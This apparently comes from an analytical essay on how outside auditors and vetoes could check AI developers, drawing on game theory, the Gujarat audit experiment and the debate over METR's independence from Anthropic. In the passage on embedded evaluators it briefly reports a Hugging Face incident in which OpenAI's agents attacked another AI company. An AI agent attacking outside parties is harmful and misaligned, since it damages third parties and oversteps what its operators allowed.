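### Collusion between the developer and the auditor

The economist Jean Tirole analysed the risk of collusion in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, an owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how productive the worker is, and can hide it but not forge it. If the worker would earn more without the owner seeing the proof, the worker can offer the supervisor part of the gain to hide it.

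The owner can prevent collusion by paying the supervisor more for producing the proof than the worker would pay to hide it. Tirole shows that contracts that remove every gain from collusion serve the owner at least as well as contracts that leave some. But they are expensive, because the owner has to outbid the worker.

In the release game, the developer gains 4 by releasing an unsafe model, so it would sacrifice up to 4 to keep the auditor quiet. Favours often benefit the recipient by less than the giver sacrifices. If the auditor gains half of what the developer sacrifices, a reward of just over 2 for revealing the danger is enough to prevent a deal. If the developer would gain 100 from the release, perhaps because it could decide a race, the reward has to exceed 50.

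No court will enforce a promise to reward an auditor for hiding a danger, so collusion depends on trust. Long relationships make that trust easier to build, which is a reason to replace auditors regularly. But a new auditor knows less about the company and may miss more.

### The experiment in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies lose control over their auditors. The state required factories with a high potential for pollution to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

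The researchers randomly assigned auditors to those factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat measurements. The remaining factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were also more truthful under the new one, so the improvement wasn't just due to more honest auditors joining.

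The factories under the new system also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties from the regulator. Honest reports probably reduced pollution because the regulator could act on them.

The reforms came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Random assignment and central payment affect the blocking threshold by removing the reward for a favourable report, and back-checks affect it by making a dishonest auditor more likely to be blamed. The first two would be fairly easy to copy for AI. Back-checks would be harder. A second team can repeat a test of whether a model gives dangerous instructions, but it can't measure the chance of a rare disaster the way a technician measures smoke.

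### Paying auditors to stay vigilant

Tirole's supervisor comes across the evidence without investing in finding it. But if good tests are expensive, a reward for evidence can fail. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a government that wants good audits of AI companies but can't tell good auditors from bad ones. Each auditor decides whether to invest in high-quality tests. The company it audits sees this choice and then decides whether to develop its system safely. In the main version of the model, good tests cost the auditor 1 and catch 60% of unsafe companies, while bad tests cost nothing extra and catch none.

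Suppose the government pays the auditor a bounty of 1.2 for every unsafe company it catches. In the cases of most interest, a company behaves safely if its auditor is good and cuts corners otherwise. A good auditor therefore catches nobody and has a payoff of −1, while a bad one gets 0. Auditors foresee this and choose bad tests, so companies cut corners. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because no auditor would collect it.

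The alternative is to pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back from any that fails to catch an unsafe company. A good auditor keeps 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and a bad one loses the payment and gets 0. Auditors therefore invest in good tests, and companies behave safely. Bova et al. also simulated auditors and companies that copy successful peers instead of reasoning backwards. Bounties failed in the simulations too. Revocable payments encouraged good auditing, but some auditors became complacent once companies were behaving well, and unsafe development returned.

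In the inspection game, by contrast, violations fell by half when the reward for finding them doubled. The developer in that game couldn't tell whether an inspection was coming, but these companies know how good their auditor is before they act. Bounties may therefore work better for surprise checks than for a permanent team of evaluators whose methods the developer knows.

The revocable payment works only if the government eventually finds out what an auditor missed. With AI, it might find out only after a serious accident. The model also assumes that companies must use an auditor and that the authorities can slow down an unsafe company once they catch it. The benefits were weaker when about ten companies dominated the market, which is closer to frontier AI than the fifty companies in the main version. And if an auditor catches nearly every company that skips precautions, companies may take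 precautions even where society would prefer them to move faster.

### Checking the auditor's work

Somebody has to discover what the auditor missed. Before 2002, American accounting firms largely reviewed each other's work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then created a public board to inspect the audits of listed companies. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares simplified versions of these two systems.

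In their model, an auditor decides how hard to look for problems in a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. If the auditor reports no problem, an overseer acting for investors can check the project again. Under the judgment system, the overseer decides how thoroughly to check after receiving the audit report and some evidence of its own. Under the commitment system, the overseer has no evidence of its own, but decides how thoroughly to check before the auditor starts work and cannot change that decision later.

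An auditor that finds a share β of bad projects pays kβ²/2 for its effort. An overseer that finds a share a of the bad projects the auditor missed pays ca²/2 for each clean report it checks. The auditor loses L if the overseer exposes a failure. Investors lose I on any bad project that neither of them finds. The table shows a hypothetical case in which L is 0.8k and I is 0.8c.

| Overseer | Bad projects the auditor finds | Missed ones the overseer finds | Bad projects nobody finds |
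|---|---|---|---|
| Has no evidence and decides after the audit | 15% | 37% | 54% |
| Has no evidence but commits in advance | 19% | 48% | 42% |
| Has perfect evidence and decides after the audit | 32% | 80% | 14% |

Commitment makes the auditor work harder because the overseer can't relax its checks when it expects the auditor to have done well. Good evidence has the same effect because it lets the overseer concentrate on the projects that are actually bad. Gao and colleagues prove that the overseer prefers the judgment system only if its evidence is good enough. Commitment becomes more attractive when checks are more expensive or when the auditor responds more strongly to the threat of punishment.

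Overseers of AI auditors will often have poor evidence and expensive tests, which is a reason to commit to a fixed programme of checks. The experts best able to judge an AI audit also tend to know the people who carried it out. The model leaves this problem out, because its auditor may be lazy but always reports its findings truthfully. If the auditor might collude with the developer, an independent overseer is more valuable than these results suggest.

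### When the developer controls the evidence

Even an honest and diligent auditor can fail if the developer decides what the auditor sees. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer that first chooses how open its system is to auditing and how much to reduce its risks. A business customer sees both choices, then decides whether to adopt the system and how closely to monitor it. If the system causes harm, the regulator can punish the developer only if it has usable evidence.

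The customer monitors less if switching suppliers would be expensive, because evidence of a fault is less useful to a customer that can't easily leave. The developer foresees this, so it makes its system just open enough to qualify for sale and reduces the risk by less than would be best for society. The paperwork looks the same as if the developer had done more.

In the worked example, the system would cause harm with probability 60% if the developer did nothing. The developer lowers this to 37% when switching is very difficult and to 27% when switching is easier. Combining easier switching with a strong independent audit lowers it to zero.

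The audit could remove the whole risk even if switching remained expensive. In the example, the developer reduces the risk by an amount equal to its exposure to penalties. The risk is 0.60, and the openness the developer needs for a sale already exposes it by 0.18, so the audit has to add only 0.42. Burnat and Davidson assume an audit that adds 1, far more than necessary. If the developer captured the auditor and cut the audit's strength to a quarter, a customer for whom switching was very expensive would still face a risk of about 15%.

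The result holds only if the developer cannot limit the auditor's access or hide its findings. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that auditors and developers can share an interest in appearing rigorous, and that an audit may then become a formality. Their model also has only one developer and takes the regulator's strictness as given.

### The dispute over today's AI evaluators

The best-known test of these ideas involves METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. METR can't block a release, but people have argued about whether it is independent enough even to report on one.

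SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

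In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) raises a separate complaint about evaluators' links to AI companies and their investors. Some billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He applies METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He suggests imagining the same arrangement with oil companies in place of AI developers.

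METR states that it is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses significant free computing credit from the companies whose models it studies. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR raised $71 million in six months. With that much money from other sources, METR is unlikely to go bankrupt if one developer stops working with it.

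But METR still needs access to unreleased models, and a developer that can withdraw that access can use it to influence METR, much as it could use a fee. Donors can push METR towards leniency or strictness. One with shares in an AI company may prefer a favourable report, while one that fears an AI catastrophe may be angrier about a missed hazard than about an unfair warning. The links that Bak-Coleman describes therefore give good reason to doubt METR's independence, but they don't show whether its judgements favour developers or go against them.

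The prospect of a job at the developer raises a similar problem. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR, has published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the AEF-1 checklist covers evaluators' current employment at the company or a direct competitor, but not jobs they recently left or are about to start. One evaluator in a METR assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

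Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a developer might reasonably fear a rival's influence over an auditor that could block its models. If a rival had that influence, the fee would reward blocking and lower the threshold for it.

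In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people can't audit a frontier AI company and contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. He still prefers the arrangement to having no evaluators inside. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security praises it as exactly the sort of oversight people have been asking for.

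Evaluators have a strong argument for working this closely with developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that problems like those behind the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught them. Gujarat's auditors could measure emissions on short visits, but an AI evaluator may need to spend months among a developer's staff and is likely to make friends with them.

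In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and it described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. Its role has since grown. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. These measures would help outsiders judge a report even if they doubted the evaluator's independence.

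If METR had a veto, a developer would have far more reason to influence its verdict, because a veto could stop a release worth billions, while a critical report may only embarrass the developer. An evaluator independent enough to publish useful reports may therefore not be independent enough to hold a veto.

### Licensing, assignment and insurance

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators, as does OpenAI. Under one proposed alternative, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls a regulatory market, the state would license private evaluators and hold them to public standards. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations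 to audit how they manage risk.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically still select and pay licensed evaluators. Evaluators would then compete for customers who may prefer an easy test. The threat of losing a licence could discourage the worst audits, but, like blame in the blocking rule, it has little effect if the state rarely discovers what an evaluator missed.

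The state could go further and assign evaluators at random and pay them from a levy on developers, as the Gujarat experiment suggests. A favourable verdict would no longer help an evaluator win its next contract. But very few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them share funders or former colleagues. Random assignment would do little about those ties.

The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer risks its own money when it misjudges a danger, so it has a reason to refuse cover or demand better safeguards. LawAI adds that an insurer may invest in safety that individual customers neglect. For example, fireproofing one house also protects the houses next door, and an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from all of that protection.

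CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. It notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify such claims. To learn what it was insuring, an insurer might have to hire the same evaluators, although it would at least want them to find the faults.

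An insurer also cares only about the part of the damage it has to pay. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of a $1 trillion accident, an insurer that covered the developer up to the commercial limit of about $20 billion would expect to lose only $200 million. It would insure the release for a $300 million premium, even though the expected damage is $10 billion.

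## How rival and downstream companies respond

An AI developer that waits for an auditor's approval may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Companies that build products on the developer's model may also change their behaviour once an auditor or regulator can block a release. These responses can make a veto unprofitable for the developer that grants it, or leave the public less safe.

### Two developers

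Suppose two AI developers, A and B, compete for the same customers. Each decides whether to give an outside auditor a veto, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B grants a veto | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A grants a veto | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A doesn't | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

In a simple example, two rival developers each decide whether to grant an outside veto. Each gets a payoff of 6 if both grant one and 3 if neither does, perhaps because with two vetoes neither has to cut corners to release first. If only one grants a veto, it gets 1 and its rival gets 8. Each developer therefore does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so neither grants a veto and each gets 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

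These payoffs leave out the trust that made a veto worthwhile in the release game. Suppose any developer that grants a veto gains a premium T from customers who wouldn't otherwise deal with it. Granting then yields 6 + T if the rival also grants and 1 + T if it doesn't. If T is above 2, each developer does better by granting whatever its rival does, so both grant.

The premium may be smaller when both developers grant a veto, since neither then stands out. If the premium is 3 for a developer that grants a veto alone but only 1 when both do, a developer does better to refuse when its rival grants one (a payoff of 8 against 7) and to grant one when its rival refuses (4 against 3). Exactly one developer then grants a veto, and each would prefer that the other do it.

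### Vetoes that depend on each other

If the trust premium is too small, the developers could sign veto agreements that take effect only if both sign. A developer that signs alone is not bound, so it still gets 3. If both sign, each gets 6. Signing therefore never hurts a developer, and it helps if the other signs too.

Both companies could still fail to sign, because neither gains by being the only one to sign. Having them sign one after the other solves this. If A has signed, B gets 6 by signing and 3 by refusing, so B signs. A can foresee this, so it signs first.

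This works only if each developer can verify that the other's veto is real. Suppose B signs but appoints an auditor that approves everything. B then gets 8 and A gets 1, unless A discovers the trick in time and withdraws, in which case both get 3. If the probability of discovery is d, B expects 8 − 5d from cheating, which is less than the 6 it would get with a real veto only if d is above 40%.

The agreement also needs a fixed list of rivals. If it takes effect when "all leading developers" have signed, a developer that wants to avoid being bound can always name some company that hasn't. A longer list makes agreement harder. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is 81% with two developers but only 59% with five. Requiring only four signatures out of five would make the agreement more likely to take effect, but each developer would then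 hope that the other four sign so that it doesn't have to.

A company that enters the market later causes a similar problem. Suppose an unbound newcomer would reduce each existing developer's payoff to 1 if the developer had accepted a veto and to 2 if it hadn't. Signing would then be worthwhile only if the chance of such a newcomer was below 75%. The developers could protect themselves by letting their vetoes lapse when an unbound rival catches up, much as Anthropic's 2026 safety policy no longer commits the company to pause if it lacks a significant lead. But the vetoes would then lapse when the race was closest and the temptation to release an unsafe model was probably greatest.

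### Commitments made one at a time

Developers may also be able to reach the better result without a joint contract. Suppose A decides first whether to grant a veto, and B decides after seeing A's choice. If B has made no commitment, it will refuse whatever A does, so A refuses too. But if B can bind itself in advance to grant a veto if A does, A gets 6 by granting and 3 by refusing, so it grants.

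In *Sequential Commitment Games*, Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2015) ask how far this idea extends. They imagine a mediator who knows the order of moves in a game but not the players' payoffs. Before the game starts, the mediator goes through every possible decision and asks the player who would make it whether it wants to commit to an action. Players may decline, but they can't withdraw a commitment once they make it, and the mediator enforces it.

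The order of these requests matters, as one of the paper's examples shows. A first chooses between two plans, and B then chooses a reply:

| A's plan | B's reply | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hostile | 1 | 4 |
| First | Friendly | 3 | 3 |
| Second | Hostile | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Friendly | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the mediator asks A first. If A doesn't commit, B can commit to a hostile reply to both plans, which leaves A with a choice between payoffs of 1 and 0. To avoid this, A commits to the second plan, and both get 2, although they could have had 3.

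A different order provably avoids such waste in every two-player game. The mediator asks about a decision only after asking about all the decisions that could follow it, and finishes one branch of the game before starting the next. The result is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for both players. The result may still be lopsided. In the example, B would commit to hostile replies and get 4, leaving A with 1.

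The proof covers sequential games in which the players know all the earlier moves and each other's payoffs. It also assumes that no player is indifferent between two outcomes if they give any player different payoffs. Real developers rarely know each other's payoffs. Also, an outcome that is efficient for two companies may be terrible for everyone else.

The guarantee fails with four players. Arieli and colleagues construct a four-player game structure in which, whatever order the mediator uses, some set of payoffs leads to an outcome that is worse for everyone than another that was available. In one example, all four could get 3, but one player commits to an outcome in which each gets 1, because if it had left the 3 available, the others would have ended up with 4 each at its expense. Many four-player games may still turn out well, and whether the guarantee holds for three players is an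 open question. The method works for any number of players if each can only end the game or pass the decision on. But with several companies at the frontier of AI, nobody can assume that unconditional pledges made one at a time will lead to the best result for them all.

### Safety pledges in a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* studies pledges in a race between two developers. A safe developer pays for precautions each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one skips them and moves faster, at speed 1.5 in the main example. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two share if they tie. But a winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

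Suppose the prize is worth 100 for each round that a safe developer needs to finish, and unsafe development leads to disaster 60% of the time. Leaving out the much smaller sums that developers earn along the way, these are the average payoffs per round:

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A is safe | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| A is unsafe | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. A lone unsafe developer gets 100 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 60 because it wins sooner but keeps the prize only 40% of the time.

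At a speed of 1.5, the paper finds that private and shared interests conflict when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers tend to become safe without rules. Below it, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so the paper treats risk-taking as desirable and punishment for it as over-regulation. But the paper counts only the developers' payoffs, so it treats a 30% chance of disaster as acceptable, which would be absurd if the disaster also harmed the public.

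Before the race, the two developers can pledge to be safe, but the pledges count only if both make them. If one developer then breaks its pledge, either the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that openly refuses to pledge faces no punishment.

The most successful strategy in the lower part of the conflict range is to pledge, keep the promise if the other side has also pledged, punish violations, and develop unsafely against anyone who refuses to pledge. Two developers that follow it each get a payoff of 50, minus a small deduction for pledging. A developer that refuses to pledge gets only 30 against this strategy, because its opponent also develops unsafely. The strategy closely resembles accepting a veto that takes effect only if the rival accepts one too. Developers that openly refuse to pledge prevail when risks are low, while most developers act safely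 without pledging when risks are high.

Pledges work less well when punishment is weak or slows the developer imposing it. A punishment of 1 cuts an offender's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so an honest developer at speed 1 can overtake it. If punishing the offender slows the honest developer by 0.3, to 0.7, it is still faster than the offender. If punishing slows it by 1, it stops completely and the offender can still win. In simulations where punishers lost this much speed, some developers made false pledges and survived. An outside institution avoids this problem because it isn't in the race, although a punishment of only 0.5 was less effective in the conflict range.

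Like the simulated auditors in Bova et al., these developers copy others who are doing better. Modeling behavior this way is called evolutionary game theory. The model has 100 developers that meet in pairs. New strategies appear so rarely that at most two exist at once, and the results are the share of time each strategy dominates. Making the developers either more or less inclined to copy success gave similar results.

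Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and they may get only one chance at the decisive race. Unlike the simulated developers, they can also plan ahead. The paper leaves pledges among more than two developers to future work. Its results are therefore better evidence about which pledges could last in an industry than about what a particular company will do next year.

### Giving up resources or a prize

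Granting a veto looks like a sacrifice, but a competitor can sometimes gain by making a sacrifice even if nobody trusts it more as a result. Paarporn and Marden (2026) describe such results in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* for Colonel Blotto games, in which two sides divide limited resources among several contests and whoever commits more to a contest wins it.

In the version they use to study concessions, each side's spending has to stay within its budget only on average. If one side has resources x and the other has y, the first expects to win this share of the total value:

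- x/(2y) if x is less than y
- 1 − y/(2x) otherwise

Suppose A and B each have 1 unit of resources and sell to different markets. A's market is worth 11 and B's is worth 10. A large rival, also with 1 unit, can attack either market and would win half of it, so it attacks A's. A keeps 5.5 and B keeps 10.

If A publicly and irrevocably gives the rival a part of its market worth 2, only 9 remains to fight over. The rival now prefers to attack B, so A keeps the whole 9 and B's payoff falls to 5.

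Giving up resources doesn't have this effect. If A discards a tenth of its resources, its market becomes easier to win, so the rival still sends nearly everything there, and A's payoff falls to about 5.0. Paarporn and Marden report that a player never gains by discarding resources but sometimes gains by conceding part of the prize. A player can also gain by transferring resources to the rival's other target, and sometimes both targets end up better off.

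In *The art of concession in General Lotto games*, Chandan, Paarporn and colleagues (2021) found that concessions don't help in a contest between only two players, because the benefit depends on having a common opponent. In a market with just two AI developers, a developer would need some other reason to grant a veto, such as gaining customers' trust.

How closely a veto resembles either concession depends on what the developer loses. If an auditor can keep the developer out of a whole line of business, such as selling hacking tools, the developer gives up a prize. If the veto mainly causes months of delay and expensive audits, the developer gives up resources, which in this model only makes it an easier target. Most vetoes over unsafe models fit neither description well, because the developer doesn't know in advance which releases it will lose.

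Even where the comparison fits, A's gain is weak evidence of improved safety. In the model, the large rival takes the part of the market that A gives up. If A stops selling hacking tools, customers can still buy them from the rival, and A has profited mostly at B's expense.

### Companies that build on the model

A hospital may buy software from a specialist that has adapted an AI model for medicine, without ever dealing with the company that trained the model. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), the developer first brings a model to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it further. The two companies share the revenue, which increases with the final level of safety.

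In the simplest case, the revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose they split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer adds 0.25 because beyond that point the extra cost would exceed its half of the extra revenue. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason.

The table shows what happens if a regulator sets a minimum for one or both companies. The first and last rows come from the paper's example, and the others apply its formulas to different minimums.

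| Minimum safety level | Level after the developer's work | Final level | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for the specialist only | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.4 for the developer only | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

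Requiring the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.4 lowers the final level from 0.5 to 0.4. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 to sell anything, so it stops investing in safety and leaves it all to the specialist. The specialist still earns a small positive payoff, so it meets the minimum but has no reason to exceed it.

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist alone backfires in this way. Laufer and colleagues prove that, if costs follow this pattern, some minimum just below the unregulated level backfires for every fixed split that gives both companies a share. They also find the effect when the companies can renegotiate the split and when the companies invest in performance as well as safety. In one example with three specialists, a minimum for the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe.

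The right pair of minimums makes both companies better off, as the last row shows. They couldn't reach this result through a promise alone, because once the developer had raised safety to 0.5, the specialist would add only 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5, increasing its payoff from 0.25 to about 0.31. Regulation prevents this, and an outside veto over both companies could do the same.

### A veto over one firm only

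A veto holder that approves everything above a known standard in effect sets a minimum. Under the model, a lenient veto over medical software could therefore reduce safety if the AI developer responds by doing less safety work. A stricter standard avoids this, but the developer can then shift most of the expense to the specialist.

A veto over the developer alone doesn't backfire in the simple model, because the specialist adds the same amount of safety as before. But the veto lowers the developer's payoff, so the developer wouldn't accept it voluntarily. The model assumes that a specialist can only make the product safer. In practice, a company that retrains the developer's AI can weaken its safeguards, and a veto over the original release wouldn't stop that.

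Customers may also respond to a veto by switching developers. Suppose developers A and B each have 50 customers, and 10% of A's models and 50% of B's are unsafe. On average, 5 of A's customers and 25 of B's receive an unsafe model. An accurate veto over A alone would protect those 5 customers, but if the delays drive more than 10 of A's customers to B, more people would receive an unsafe model than with no veto. An accurate veto over B alone would protect 25, and any customers who left B for A would also be safer than before. If safer developers are more willing to grant a veto, it may be granted where it does the least good.

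## What developers and governments have put in place, and who can undo it

In the release game, a model stays off the market once an auditor blocks it. A real developer may be able to release the model anyway, or cancel the auditor's right first. The less a developer would lose by overriding the veto in either of these ways, the weaker the veto is.

### The cost of an override

In the release game, the developer gains 4 by releasing an unsafe model and 10 by releasing a safe one. If it overrides the auditor's block, it loses k through fines, lost customers or staff resignations. If k is below 4, the developer overrides every block, and the bank is no better off than it would be without an auditor. If k is at least 4, the developer obeys correct blocks, but it still overrides false ones when k is below 10, because it gains more from releasing a safe model than it loses by overriding.

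Both sides can gain from this. The table uses the release game's cautious auditor, which blocks 30% of safe models and passes 2% of unsafe ones.

| Cost of an override | Blocks the developer overrides | Bank's expected payoff from cooperating | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All | −1.80 | 0, because the bank refuses |
| 5 | False blocks only | 4.08 | 5.97 |
| 8 | False blocks only | 4.08 | 5.34 |
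| 12 | None | 2.82 | 4.92 |

When overriding the auditor costs the developer 5 instead of 12, the bank gets the safe models that the auditor would have blocked. The bank can also infer from an override that the model is safe, because the developer would pay 5 only to release a safe model.

This reasoning works only if the bank knows how tempted the developer is to release an unsafe model. Suppose one developer in five would gain 8 from an unsafe release instead of 4. Such a developer would override blocks even when they were correct, and about 22% of the models released by an override would be unsafe. An overconfident developer could do the same harm without bad intentions if it trusted its own tests more than the auditor's.

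The cost of an override also has to rise as models become more valuable. If the next generation of models multiplies the developer's payoffs by ten, the temptation rises to 40, and a cost of 5 no longer deters unsafe releases. An override would then have to cost between 40 and 100 to stop them while still letting the developer correct false blocks. A fixed fine therefore becomes a weaker deterrent over time. A fine set as a share of revenue keeps pace, unless a single release is worth far more than the developer's current revenue suggests, as it might be in a race.

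A developer may find it easier to cancel the veto right than to defy a particular block. If it can end the agreement with a week's notice, cancelling delays it by little more than a week. Requiring a long notice period would prevent this.

### Central bankers whom the government can overrule

*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), by the economist Susanne Lohmann, models a government that can overrule its central banker but incurs a loss when it does. Lohmann started from Rogoff's strict central banker, who keeps inflation low but does too little to soften large shocks. After an ordinary shock, the government would lose more than it gained by overruling the banker, so the banker can ignore its wishes. After an extreme shock, the banker gives way just far enough to avoid being overruled.

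In the earlier inflation example, suppose the banker gives output half the weight that the public does, and people expect inflation of 0.5%. A shock then threatens to cut output by 6%. Left alone, the banker would choose inflation of 2.5%, while the government would prefer 3.75%. The government would gain about 3.1 from an override, measured by the reduction in the public's loss. If an override also imposes a loss of 1 on the government, the banker raises inflation to about 3.04%, and the government no longer gains by overriding. After a shock of 2%, the government would gain only about 0.7 before that loss, so the banker can keep inflation at the rate they prefer.

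An AI auditor might likewise give way on the releases the developer cares about most. Giving way is useful in central banking, because a strict banker does the most damage after an extreme shock. It is riskier with AI, because the developer will push hardest for its most valuable models, and those may include unsafe ones that it is especially tempted to release. A long period without overrides could therefore mean that the auditor has been backing down.

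Governments are often reluctant to make their commitments hard to override. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) identify the consequences of going back on a commitment as a key reason why policymakers avoid strong ones. An AI developer has a further reason to delay granting a veto that is hard to cancel, because it can still grant one next year, when it knows more about how good the auditors are. This favours short trials, which are most of what developers have agreed to so far.

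### Safety boards inside the companies

Years before the current evaluators arrived, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board with something close to a veto. It was supposed to review powerful new models before either company released them. In 2024, The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed that it had run a small test before the board reviewed the model.

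Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors that the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. One of the directors, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found that the board had approved only one. Partly because of episodes like this, the directors lost trust in Altman and dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within five days.

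The safety board belonged to the two companies it was meant to restrain, and both seem to have suffered little for bypassing it. In the override game, this corresponds to a k well below the temptation.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is in a stronger position. Its members sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When Delaware's attorney general agreed to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the terms gave the committee the power to demand safety measures, including halting a release. OpenAI would risk a dispute with the state if it took that power away.

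The committee therefore holds a package veto, and overriding it could be expensive. But the Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it loses money when a valuable model stays unreleased. If the committee wants nearly the same outcomes as the company, it will accept almost anything the company wants to propose. Outsiders couldn't tell whether this is the case just from seeing that the committee had blocked nothing.

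Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors. No outsider had the right to enforce the original pledge or block the change.

This closely resembles Kydland and Prescott's problem. The pledge was attractive when Anthropic made it, and became harder to keep as competition increased. Anthropic did at least change the policy openly, so customers who dislike the new version can consider that before relying on the next model. But anyone who had invested in the company or joined it because of the old pledge had already made that decision.

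### What METR can do at Anthropic

The agreement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 gives METR a strong right to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as writing that it cannot veto publication, but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic's employees can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

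METR can't use any of this to stop a release or a training run. In Anthropic's system, only Anthropic has vetoes, and they cover what evaluators publish. Reuters reports that the company has three tiers of evaluators and that those in the lowest need its approval before they publish anything. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. In effect, Anthropic can veto SecureBio's report as a whole (a package veto) and individual parts of METR's (an item veto).

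If a company can veto individual parts of a report without readers knowing, it can seriously mislead them by cutting the worst finding and keeping the praise. METR's right to object in public makes this much harder. If readers learn that Anthropic cut the evidence for a conclusion, they can trust the conclusion less, so Anthropic has less to gain from a cut it can't defend.

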